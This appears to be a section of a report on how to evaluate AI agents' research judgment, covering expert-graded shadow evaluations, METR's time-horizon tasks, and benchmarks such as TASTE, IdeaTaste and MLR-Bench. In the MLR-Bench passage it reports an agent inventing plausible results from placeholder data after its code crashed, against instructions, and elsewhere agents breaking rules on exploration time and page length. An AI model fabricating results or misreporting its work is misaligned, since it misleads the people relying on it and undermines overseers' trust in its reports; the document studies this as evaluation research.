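Builders can reduce the first error by improving the grader, as Cognition did, which took more than 40 hours of a maintainer's time per task. A better grader doesn't reduce the second, because grading a bug fix more carefully doesn't show how well an agent chooses experiments. METR's maintainers were also judging short changes against the established conventions of projects they knew well, and a new research question has no such conventions. To estimate q, evaluators have to give agents work that no program can grade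 and find people qualified to judge it.

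## Open-ended research graded by experts

The simplest way to have experts judge an agent's paper is to submit it to a conference, which already has reviewers. Sakana AI did this in 2025 with AI Scientist-v2, a system that comes up with an idea, runs the experiments and writes the paper. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Sakana submitted three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and authors and reviewers did not know each other's identities. One manuscript scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The same year, the company Intology reported that ACL, a leading conference on language technology, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, although people had helped prepare the manuscript and respond to the reviewers.

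Blind review keeps reviewers from marking a paper down because an AI system wrote it. But one acceptance in three attempts is too little evidence to estimate reliably how often a system succeeds. The 95% confidence interval for its true acceptance rate runs from about 1% to 91%.

Reviewers also add noise. In the NeurIPS experiments with two committees, about half of the variation in scores was subjective. Conferences match papers to reviewers automatically, often badly. NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine the main arguments but not to verify every line.

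Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. Sakana's experiment is more informative than a selective announcement because readers know about the other two manuscripts.

### Giving an agent someone else's question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to keep the task open-ended but replace the hurried reviewer with someone who knew the question well. In their shadow evaluations, an agent works on the central research question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors, who have spent months on the same problem, grade the result as they would a conference submission. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't look up the answer or remember it from training.

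The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, is about how language models' personas (the characters they adopt) are structured and how far people can control them. The other is about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and how to detect distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model is used on and the data it was trained on.

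The authors wrote out their questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped choose budgets large enough for a serious attempt. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a scaffold (software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools). Each agent had its own computer, the open web, rented graphics processors and $3,000 in credit for using the model, and could hand work to subagents and check its spending and remaining time. One subagent acted as a referee and saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. The agents could also send drafts to three outside AI reviewing tools.

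The two agents originally had five days. By the deadline, both had submitted drafts that their own referee rated "Weak Reject", along with lists of what they would do with more time. The team gave them a sixth day to see the best they could do. It also fixed a bug in OpenClaw and asked the agents to rewrite their papers, which were almost impossible to understand.

### Two rejections

The authors of the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers.

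| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 (reject) | 1 of 6 (strong reject) |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand" and suspected that the agent had made its choices after seeing the results. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, called its main conclusion "a huge leap" because the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would.

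The literature reviews also impressed the reviewers, and the agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the reviewers had started with. One result from the personas agent interested them. Earlier research had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly much more widely. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

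The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing every technical problem except the OpenClaw bug. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause and repaired it. The agents' technical success surprised the study's coauthors, twelve of whom had made predictions before seeing any results. Of the eleven who answered the question about likely failures, nine had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The coauthors' median estimates were a 30% chance of a paper that deserved at least a weak accept and a 60% chance of a lesser finding that would interest the original authors.

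The agents did well at the part of research that automatic graders commonly cover and badly at most of the rest, as critics of requiring automatic grading would expect.

### Judgment, money and instructions

Kirgis and colleagues identify five recurring failures. Only three are mainly failures of judgment.

| Failure | What the agents did | Mainly a matter of |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudging what is publishable | Rejected hypotheses using small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and presented weak negative results as important findings | Judgment |
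| Responding uncreatively to criticism | Added caveats instead of changing the data or the method | Judgment |
| Not backtracking effectively | Dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards | Judgment |
| Using resources poorly | Left more than half of their model credit unspent | Resources |
| Drifting from instructions | Broke rules on exploration time, outside reviews and length | Instructions |

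The personas agent planned to spend 42 hours exploring and compare three methods. A quick test of one method gave some positive results, so the agent ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It had hoped to show that training a trait into a model would also change behavior the training hadn't covered, but an early test found no such effect and the agent dropped the claim. It then built the paper around a negative finding, until a fair comparison with a rival method overturned that finding too. The agent spent part of the extra day on a nine-hour test of another method, which also failed.

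An agent that drops a hypothesis after one small failed test risks discarding a sound one. Suppose a sound hypothesis passes a small, noisy test only 30% of the time. An agent that tested three sound hypotheses once each would see all of them fail 34% of the time, and would then conclude that there was nothing to find. The agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so giving up early left them with their weakest ones.

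The agents sometimes showed good judgment. When a replication on a second model seemed to reverse the TabPFN agent's negative finding, the agent checked the statistics, as a careful researcher should, and found an error. The team also found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make their conclusions look better. Both agents had started with more marketable claims and given them up.

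The agents received good criticism but made little use of it. In about fifteen rounds of revision, their own AI referee never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. For example, it wrote that failure with six hand-designed statistics "does not establish no advantage", an inference that Nguyen later saw as a huge leap in reasoning. But the AI reviews listed serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents treated all of them as about equally important. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

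If an AI referee can reliably recognize good research, LLM judges could grade open-ended work, and developers could use their verdicts in training. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility but say they can't tell how accurate the referee was. Both papers were bad, so a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

A program could have caught most of the failures to follow instructions or use resources. For example, both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review. Benchmark builders can test for such failures automatically, and developers can train models to avoid them, so they are poor examples of what benchmarks leave out because they need automatic grading.

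The categories overlap. In pilot runs, the agents committed to an approach too early, so the team required them to explore for 48 hours before writing, unless a subagent judged that they had explored enough. An agent that stops after five hours is ignoring its instructions and also misjudging how much it has learned. The money it didn't spend could have paid for larger tests of the ideas it dropped. Following instructions more closely might therefore have prevented some of the bad judgments, but probably not all, since the TabPFN agent explored into the second day and still settled on a conclusion its evidence couldn't support.

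The study's coauthors disagree about what to call these failures. Some see a lack of creativity, some see poor judgment, and others think the agents became locked into an early belief. The reviewers' objections hold whichever explanation is right, but knowing the right one would help developers decide what to fix.

### How much two papers can show

To test whether the scaffold had caused the failures, the team repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, with the same time and credit budgets. Nearly all of the failures recurred, so they are unlikely to be specific to Claude Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw, though many coauthors still thought that a better model or scaffold might improve the results.

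The study has only three full runs on two questions, plus two pilot runs in which the model did no extended reasoning. Two rejections out of two are compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 78%. The scores were near the bottom of the scale, which makes such a high rate implausible, but they don't show how an agent would do on an easier or more incremental question.

The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. METR could hide from software maintainers whether a person or an AI had written a code change, but a shadow evaluation can't easily hide authorship from graders who supplied the question. The reviewers were also coauthors of the study, and one member of its core team, Stephan Rabanser, was a coauthor of the original TabPFN paper. The agents' own referee found many of the same faults, which is some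 evidence against bias. The team has published the reviews and, for the paper that is now public, the agent's detailed logs, so other experts can check the verdict.

Researchers also had to use judgment in choosing the papers, setting up the scaffold and interpreting the logs. Some of their choices helped the agents, such as picking the model that did best in trial runs, extending the deadline and asking for clearer drafts. But some of them have doubts about runaway self-improvement, which could have affected how they interpreted ambiguous behavior. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they recruited collaborators who didn't all share their views, and would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future.

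The agents had six days, whereas the original authors had worked for months, so the study also doesn't show how agents compare with people who have the same amount of time. A skilled researcher with six days and the same budget might also have written a paper that NeurIPS would reject. The study does test whether someone can hand a whole project to an agent and get back publishable research, which is how many forecasts expect automated research to work.

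### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

METR saw a similar contrast in June 2026 when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before release. On a set of 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve (METR, 2026). On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. This is only one task, but the evaluator was different, the model was stronger, and METR's team doesn't share the background of the team behind the shadow evaluations.

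By then, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In January, METR (2026) had acknowledged that its time-horizon suite contained relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. In May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's updated evaluations in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite includes much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. The main results are that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the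 best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites The Information.

Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because few people will spend weeks on a test task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much uncertainty about human times affects the results of METR's method. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

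A steady error of that kind does not affect the doubling time, since it multiplies every horizon by the same amount, but an error that grows with task length does. Suppose METR's estimates are accurate for one-hour tasks but double the true length for tasks listed at 40 hours. Going from 1 hour to 40 takes 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months at the reported rate. The true rise would be from 1 hour to 20, which is 4.3 doublings in the same 19 months, so the true doubling time would be about 4.4 months. That would still be fast, and nobody has shown that the estimates err in this way. ErnestScribbler raises a related concern that people who attempted the harder tasks may have been more skilled, and has asked METR for the data to check.

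### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. Designing evaluations takes judgment because an evaluation can run perfectly and still measure something trivial, or fail to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, and researchers may discover this only after using it. Wen and colleagues expect evaluation design to become the next bottleneck. Like the maintainers in METR's study of code, the graders were also the people who would use the work.

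The staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas the verdict a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". Faisal reports the same two verdicts but says that no model cleared the bar, which contradicts the verdict on Opus 5.5.

The verdicts are compatible if METR's bar is lower than the standard its staff would require to use an evaluation. Faisal reads them that way and describes the newest designs as promising but not usable. Neither article says what the bar represents, how many designs the staff scored or how human designers would have done. On this evidence, the best models have come close to an acceptable standard but haven't designed an evaluation that METR wants.

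In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This matters for grading because LLM judges need to tell good reasoning from bad if they are to replace experts on open-ended work. But philosophy is a demanding test, and a model that judges philosophical arguments poorly might still judge an experiment well. The AI referee in the shadow evaluations, for example, found many of the right faults.

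These results help show how fast AI is improving at judgment-heavy work, which matters more to forecasts than how well it does that work now. METR's earlier messiness ratings couldn't address this because a program could grade every task. The new tasks show improvement over the past year but not its rate. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about tenfold in a year. Over roughly the same period, AI performance on evaluation design went from clearly below a bar to borderline above it. We can't tell which improvement is larger, because a verbal scale doesn't measure the distance between its steps. Two verdicts on one kind of task can't establish Faisal's conclusion that AI is improving far more slowly where success is hard to define, though it may be true.

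Matt Putz, who co-wrote METR's update, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and he expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the shadow evaluations, welcomed METR's move toward more creative tests. He wasn't surprised that the models fell short, and said researchers need to do much more work to understand the problem fully.

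### What expert grading costs

To test whether a new model has doubled the rate at which an agent writes acceptable papers, from 20% to 40%, evaluators would need about 80 papers from each model. That sample would give them an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. With the budget from the shadow evaluations, model credit alone could cost $240,000 per model. If each review took an expert two days, grading one model's papers would take 160 days of work. The evaluators would also need 80 research teams willing to share unpublished questions.

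A question also becomes less reliable as a test once its answer is published. The personas paper is now public, so a future model might have been trained on the answer, and an agent with web access could look it up. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use new unpublished papers as test cases. This solves the problem but makes it harder to measure a trend. If next year's agent gets a 4 out of 6 on a new question, the model may have improved, the question may have been easier, or the reviewer may have been more lenient. Running the older model on the new question too would help separate these explanations, but it would roughly double the cost.

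Slow grading also means that results are soon out of date. The team asked its coauthors in advance what agents could do as of June 2026, and published its results on August 10, after spending more than a hundred hours reading logs. By late November, METR was reporting on Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra. The team had planned to repeat the work with several newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, but even a quick repeat will usually cover models that their developers are about to replace.

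Expert grading can show, often convincingly, that an agent failed at a particular project, but it is poorly suited to measuring small differences or steady trends.

### Getting more from each case

The core team behind the shadow evaluations belongs to CRUX, a group that evaluates AI "in real-world environments where success cannot be neatly specified or automatically graded" (quoted in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?*, 2026). CRUX calls this approach open-world evaluation. Because its samples are small, CRUX reads the agent's logs to learn more from each one. The logs can show that an agent abandoned its best ideas in the first ten hours, or that it responded to sound criticism with caveats. A score of 1 out of 6 leaves out these details, which suggest what a developer could try to fix.

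Readers have to trust the evaluators more than they would trust a program, so the team tried to make its decisions visible. It documented every human intervention, collected predictions before anyone saw the results, and described its own biases. It also told the agents they were being evaluated and gave them the NeurIPS review criteria. Knowing this may change how the agents behave, but the team argues that hiding an evaluation from capable models is becoming infeasible, and that being open about it lets evaluators specify exactly what they want.

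Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping automatically graded tasks and using them alongside blind review and shadow evaluations, because each may give a different picture of how fast agents are improving. This is sensible because the methods fail in different ways. If an agent did well on all three, narrow tasks, a lucky choice of reviewers or lenient graders would be unlikely to explain the result.

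Epoch AI suggests reducing the cost by using contests and institutions where people already judge each other's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges graded AI systems' solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. This went so smoothly that few people remarked on how unusual it was for a benchmark. Epoch AI proposes extending the idea to law reviews, short-story contests and best-paper awards at machine learning conferences.

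The reliability of expert grading depends on the existing judges. Olympiad judges mark proofs using clear criteria refined over decades. Reviewers at machine learning conferences disagree much more, so a best-paper award would be a noisy measure of an agent's research. Developers could at least prevent failures from going unreported by registering every AI-written submission before review.

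## Tests that turn research judgment into questions with answers

Expert grading is slow because somebody has to assess every new piece of work. Some benchmark builders avoid this by asking about judgments they already have answers for, so a program only has to compare a model's choice with the answer key. If this works, much of the argument against automatic grading fails, because even research taste could be scored in seconds. But the answers are hard to find. Builders have taken them from past experimental results, experts' preferences and how a field later received the work. Others write a rubric and have an LLM judge apply it.

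### Predicting which idea worked

A team that picks two ideas out of ten never learns how the other eight would have performed. Published papers sometimes fill this gap by reporting how a new method and several older ones performed on the same benchmarks. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) turns such comparisons into a test of 1,585 questions. Each question describes a goal, such as getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and two ideas for reaching it. The correct answer is the idea that performed better on more benchmarks.

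A language model extracted ideas and their results from papers at leading AI conferences. The researchers paired ideas only within a single paper, so that both had been tested under the same conditions, and 16 students corrected the questions. At least one idea in every pair appeared after June 1, 2024, when the training data of the main model, GPT-4.1, ended, so the model could not have remembered the result.

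GPT-4.1 answered 51.9% of the questions correctly, and 77% after further training on 6,000 older pairs of ideas. Other leading models of the time, including o3, stayed at around 50% even when they could consult earlier papers. Wen and colleagues call this no better than guessing. But they asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and gave credit only if the model picked the right idea both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so a score near 50% may reflect some ability.

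People found the task hard too. The team recruited 25 experts in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and had five of them vote on each of 45 pairs in their own specialties. The majority was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system on 29 (64.4%). Seven pairs is a small difference, and the experts spent only about nine minutes on each question. Still, the result casts doubt on the assumption that researchers have good taste and models lack it. Picking the best expert for each topic in hindsight raised the human score to only 60%.

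The system also predicted the results of 33 unpublished comparisons and got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), took its answers from public leaderboards and found that specially trained small models matched or beat leading models without that training. Both results suggest that models can learn to make these predictions from an answer key, as they learn mathematics.

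The test leaves out much of what makes the decision hard. Wen and colleagues removed pairs with fewer than three benchmarks and pairs that tied, although "no clear difference" is a common result in a real project. They also removed papers that mainly rethink or explain existing methods, which would probably exclude a study like *Spurious Rewards*. Almost every remaining idea was good enough for somebody to publish or use as a baseline. The system's accuracy hardly depended on which idea was newer, even though backing the newer one would be an obvious shortcut, since authors seldom publish a method that loses to its rivals.

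The answer key also rewards only benchmark wins, so an experiment that merely shows why a model falls short would earn no credit.

### Agreeing with experts

When there is no outcome to check against, a benchmark builder can ask experts what they would choose. *TASTE*, an Anthropic benchmark by Baig, Joren and Benton, asks models to predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 prompts, such as one asking for research to anticipate unfamiliar attacks. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

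The researchers' first scores hardly agreed. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals written for the same prompt, researchers in the other pair shared that preference 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. Discussion alone didn't help. Agreement rose when Baig and colleagues kept only judgments a researcher was highly confident in, and rose further when they also required a clear gap between the two proposals' scores.

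| Comparisons kept after discussion (same prompt) | Number | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|---|
| All | 353 | 49% |
| Strong confidence | 65 | 68% |
| Strong confidence and a gap of at least 2 points | 19 | 83% |

About 5% of the comparisons pass both filters. To get enough questions, Baig and colleagues added pairs of proposals written for different prompts. The final benchmark has 92 pairs, and they estimate that experts would agree with its answers 77% of the time.

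That figure limits what a score can mean. Suppose that there is a consensus view of each pair and that every expert independently matches it with probability r. Two experts agree if both match the consensus or both miss it, so their rate of agreement is

A = r² + (1 − r)²

If A is 0.77, r is about 0.87. A model that always knew the consensus would therefore score 87% against one expert's answers, and could reach 100% only by also predicting that expert's mistakes. At the 53% agreement rate before filtering, r is about 0.62, so even a perfect judge would score only 62%, almost the same as guessing. Real experts aren't equally reliable, but the calculation shows why the team had to discard so many comparisons.

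Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, the highest of the 19 models. If all 19 had been guessing, the best would often have scored nearly as high, because there were only 92 questions. The effect of reasoning is better evidence of skill. Fable 5 scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% when it reasoned at length, and longer reasoning helped by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with taste. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that answered the prompt closely, despite instructions not to. Accuracy on 18 pairs written for the same prompt rose by 17 points when the team hid the prompt.

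Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 37% of cases, more careful reading or writing might have fixed the problem, such as a misread proposal, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work. In 44%, the researchers differed in their research judgment itself, because they expected different things to work or weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. A benchmark builder can raise agreement by correcting mistakes or by removing cases where researchers' judgments really differ, and the filters in TASTE probably do both.

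The answer key records one confident researcher's opinion of which proposals are better. Nobody has carried out the proposals to see whether the preferred ones lead to better research.

### Waiting for the field's verdict

A third source of answers is what other researchers later did with the work. TastyBench, which appeared in December 2025, uses this kind of evidence to test whether models can pick out promising research. Baig and colleagues place it among benchmarks that measure taste through citation counts and citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. A paper with 30 citations after 15 months has averaged two a month. Grading by citations requires no panel of experts, and it can credit a useful tool or a clarifying experiment that never got the top score on a benchmark.

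But citations also depend on things that have little to do with the choice of idea. A well-known laboratory attracts readers, a crowded field has more people who might cite a paper, and releasing working code makes a method easy to build on. A paper may lose citations to a rival that came out the week before, and a mistaken paper can collect them from people correcting it. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), which trains a model on pairs of papers labeled by their relative citations, describes the count as a "community verdict". That is fair, but a model that predicts the count well may have learned what is fashionable, while a company deciding how to use two weeks of computing time mostly wants to know what will work.

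According to Zhang and colleagues, AI Idea Bench estimates whether a proposal is feasible partly from the citations of papers related to its steps. They object that these citations measure the influence of the earlier papers and don't show whether the methods suit the new plan or would work together.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead used a field's later papers and gave the agents no list to choose from. The agents could search the literature of four areas of AI up to the end of 2025, and each wrote a research proposal. The team then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers published in those areas between January and August 2026. A language model checked whether a paper and a proposal had the same type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and gave more credit for the rarer kinds of match.

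Researchers working at the same time don't all have the same ideas, so the 2026 papers scored only 11–14% when compared with one another. The agents' proposals reached about 18% of that human level. The agents often identified the problems people were working on but seldom proposed the same approaches. For example, researchers made a large model more efficient to run by training it to reuse its recently loaded parts, while an agent proposed leaving the model unchanged and using software to predict which parts to load next.

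This is closer to the situation of a researcher facing an open field than choosing between two ideas is. But a model can match the field without having good ideas. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers. An agent would also get little credit for an excellent idea that nobody else had.

Zhong and colleagues therefore asked 11 reviewers to rate 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. The proposals averaged 50 out of 100 for expected success, and the papers averaged 71. Proposals that no paper resembled scored lowest, at 47, evidence that most were weak and not merely ahead of their time. The comparison favors the papers, though, because their authors had usually tried the idea and dropped what failed. The reviewers also recognized the AI's work 86% of the time, and none of the six models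 was among the strongest available.

### Letting a model apply a rubric

An LLM judge can grade research without a recorded outcome. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) contains 201 open-ended tasks drawn from workshops at three leading machine learning conferences. Each task gives the agent little more than a workshop's description of its topic, and the agent has to find an idea, write a proposal, run experiments and produce a paper. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, score the work from 1 to 10 for qualities such as novelty, soundness and significance, and the benchmark averages their scores.

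Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, handled the experiments for ten of the tasks. In eight of them, it reported results from synthetic or placeholder data instead of the experiments it was supposed to run. Typically the code had crashed, and the agent made up plausible numbers so that it could finish, even when its instructions forbade fabrication. The models tested date from 2025, and the agents in the 2026 shadow evaluations showed no sign of hiding or misrepresenting experiments.

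The LLM judges could inspect the code and logs, so they caught more fabrication than the human reviewers, who mostly read the papers and noticed implausible numbers. One reviewer objected that the paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored about 0.5.

Chen and colleagues compared their LLM judges with ten experienced conference reviewers, two for each paper. The gap between an LLM judge's score and a reviewer's was not significantly larger than the gap between two reviewers' scores. That is reassuring, but a sample this small could miss a real difference, and two reviewers can give the same paper very different scores.

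The two LLM judges sometimes disagreed widely as well. When Chen and colleagues compared their own research agent with Sakana's AI Scientist-v2 on ten tasks, each judge ranked a different agent higher.

| Judge | AI Scientist-v2, overall | MLR-Agent, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Average | 4.25 | 3.95 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also run the experiments for MLR-Agent, so it may have given higher scores to work like its own. Whatever the reason, the average hides a complete disagreement about which agent is better.

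Judges can also fail to tell proposals apart at all. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave each of 201 proposals by the model o4-mini an overall score of 8 out of 10. When o4-mini later had to turn ideas into finished papers, the two judges gave its work an average score of about 4.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

The largest comparison with experts found the same leniency. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 25,139 sets of ratings from scientists on hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in those scientists' papers. No LLM judge's scores correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality, such as novelty or the chance of being true. The scientists rated weak ideas harshly, while the judges rated nearly everything a little above the middle of the scale. The judges also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more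 novel than the scientists' own, which is a problem for anyone using one model to grade another.

The study covered biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used models from 2025 as judges. Newer judges seem to do better on AI research. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. The average correlation between experts was 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's correlation with them was 0.59. In *LigBench* (2026), an LLM judge picked the same idea as experts in 71–79% of 100 pairs, depending on the quality being judged. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with individual experts 68% of the time when comparing AI-written research reports, more often than two experts agreed with each other. That result is based on only ten pairs.

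These results support using a good LLM judge in place of a single expert, but they don't show that either is right. A correlation of 0.57 means that one expert's scores account for about a third of the variation in another's. A judge can reach the same correlation by being wrong as often as the experts are, or by overrating well-written proposals as they do. InsightPro's experts and judges agreed least on soundness, which matters most for deciding whether a result is real.

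Some measures of agreement are also easy to satisfy. *AlphaIdeaBench* (Zhou, Yang et al., 2026) compared a judge's novelty scores for the problems and methods of 600 papers with scores derived from conference reviews. The two differed by at most one point on 94–97% of the papers. But the scale runs from 1 to 5, and the average score was about 3. A judge that gave every paper a 3 would be within one point of any paper that scored 2, 3 or 4. The scores matched exactly for only 43–58% of the papers. Even this agreement may partly result from using the same model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, both as the judge and to turn the reviews into scores.

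Bao and colleagues trained a small open model on the scientists' preferences, and it predicted them better than one reviewer predicted another's. As with the forecasts of experimental results, the model improved once it had answers to learn from. Zhang and colleagues caution that showing a model judge agrees with experts about one quality, such as how well a survey is organized, doesn't validate its scores for another, such as whether the citations support the text.

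### The same ideas before and after the experiments

Experts and LLM judges both give their verdicts before anyone has done the research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether such verdicts can substitute for the outcome. They started with ideas for new ways of prompting language models, which experts had rated in an earlier study. NLP researchers had written some of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written the others. The team randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and writing a short paper. These researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

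| Average score (1–10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, the AI's ideas scored significantly higher than people's on all four measures. Afterwards they scored lower on all four, although with only 43 ideas those final differences could be due to chance. Scores fell significantly more for the AI's ideas than for people's.

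The reviewers' comments help explain the drop. Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would be worth accepting if its experiments succeeded, which was "pretty hard to predict". Afterwards, they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high running costs. A planned study with human participants was dropped from six of the AI's ideas because it was too expensive, but excluding those ideas did not change the conclusions.

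More important for a benchmark builder, the early scores barely predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after it was carried out was −0.09 for the AI's ideas and 0.16 for people's. AI ideas rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting afterward (−0.32). The sample is too small to rule out a useful relationship, since with 19 human ideas the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.57. Noisy reviews also weaken the measured correlation. If the scores at each stage were 70% reliable, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35.

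Even so, this is a serious problem for tests that use early opinions as ground truth. An answer key made from the first set of scores would have favored the AI's ideas and rewarded models for agreeing with judgments that the experiments did not support. Training a model on that key might well make the problem worse by teaching it to write proposals that look exciting.

Si and colleagues suggest training models on the results of past projects instead, as Wen and colleagues did. The 33 unpublished comparisons on which Wen's system scored 63.6% came from projects in this same line of work. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't show that the system beat the reviewers, but known outcomes look like the sounder basis. Even known outcomes don't fully settle an idea's value. Someone reviewing a four-page paper that reports a hundred hours of work is much better informed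 than someone reviewing a proposal, but still can't tell whether the idea will matter in three years or hold up in a much larger model.

### Has the exclusion gone or moved?

These tests make it harder to defend the strong claim that judgment-heavy work can't be graded. A program can score a choice between two research ideas, and the score is informative when an experiment determines the correct answer. The tests also provide some of the first numbers for q, the success rate on the work that ordinary benchmarks omit.

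But these tests still include only questions with a clear answer. For each question, Wen and colleagues needed two finished experiments and a winner. Baig and colleagues needed a confident expert and a clear preference, which left about one comparison in twenty. A citation benchmark needs papers old enough to have been cited. The builders keep the judgments that turned out to be clear, but a researcher can't tell in advance which those will be. A model could do well on all these tests and still be poor at the disputed cases, where good judgment matters most.

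In most of the tests, the model also chooses from a short list. This is only a partial limitation, because a model that compares two ideas well can sort through many. Suppose 16 ideas compete in a knockout tournament and the model picks the better idea in 77% of matches. The best idea has to win four rounds, so it wins the tournament 35% of the time (0.77⁴), compared with 6% if the model guesses. At 64% accuracy, the best idea wins about 17% of the time. Errors in real tournaments wouldn't be independent, but even a mediocre judge could save a team a lot of computing time.

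Somebody still has to come up with the 16 ideas, notice that a project needs new ones, or realize that the goal was wrong. MLR-Bench and IdeaTaste let the agent find its own idea, but their answer keys are less certain. MLR-Bench relies on LLM judges that can rank the same two agents in opposite orders, and IdeaTaste rewards agreement with the crowd. METR avoided both problems when it asked models to design evaluations, but only by having its own staff do the scoring.

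None of these tests includes the question of whether a model is ready to launch. Zhang and colleagues sort evaluations of automated research into six groups, from literature reviews to complete projects, and none covers launch decisions, though a survey of research tools isn't the most likely place to find such a test. The test would be hard to build from past outcomes because companies never see how a model they held back would have done. Its answer key would contain many mistaken launches, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o update, but almost no models that were wrongly held back.

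## Measurements of AI use in real research work

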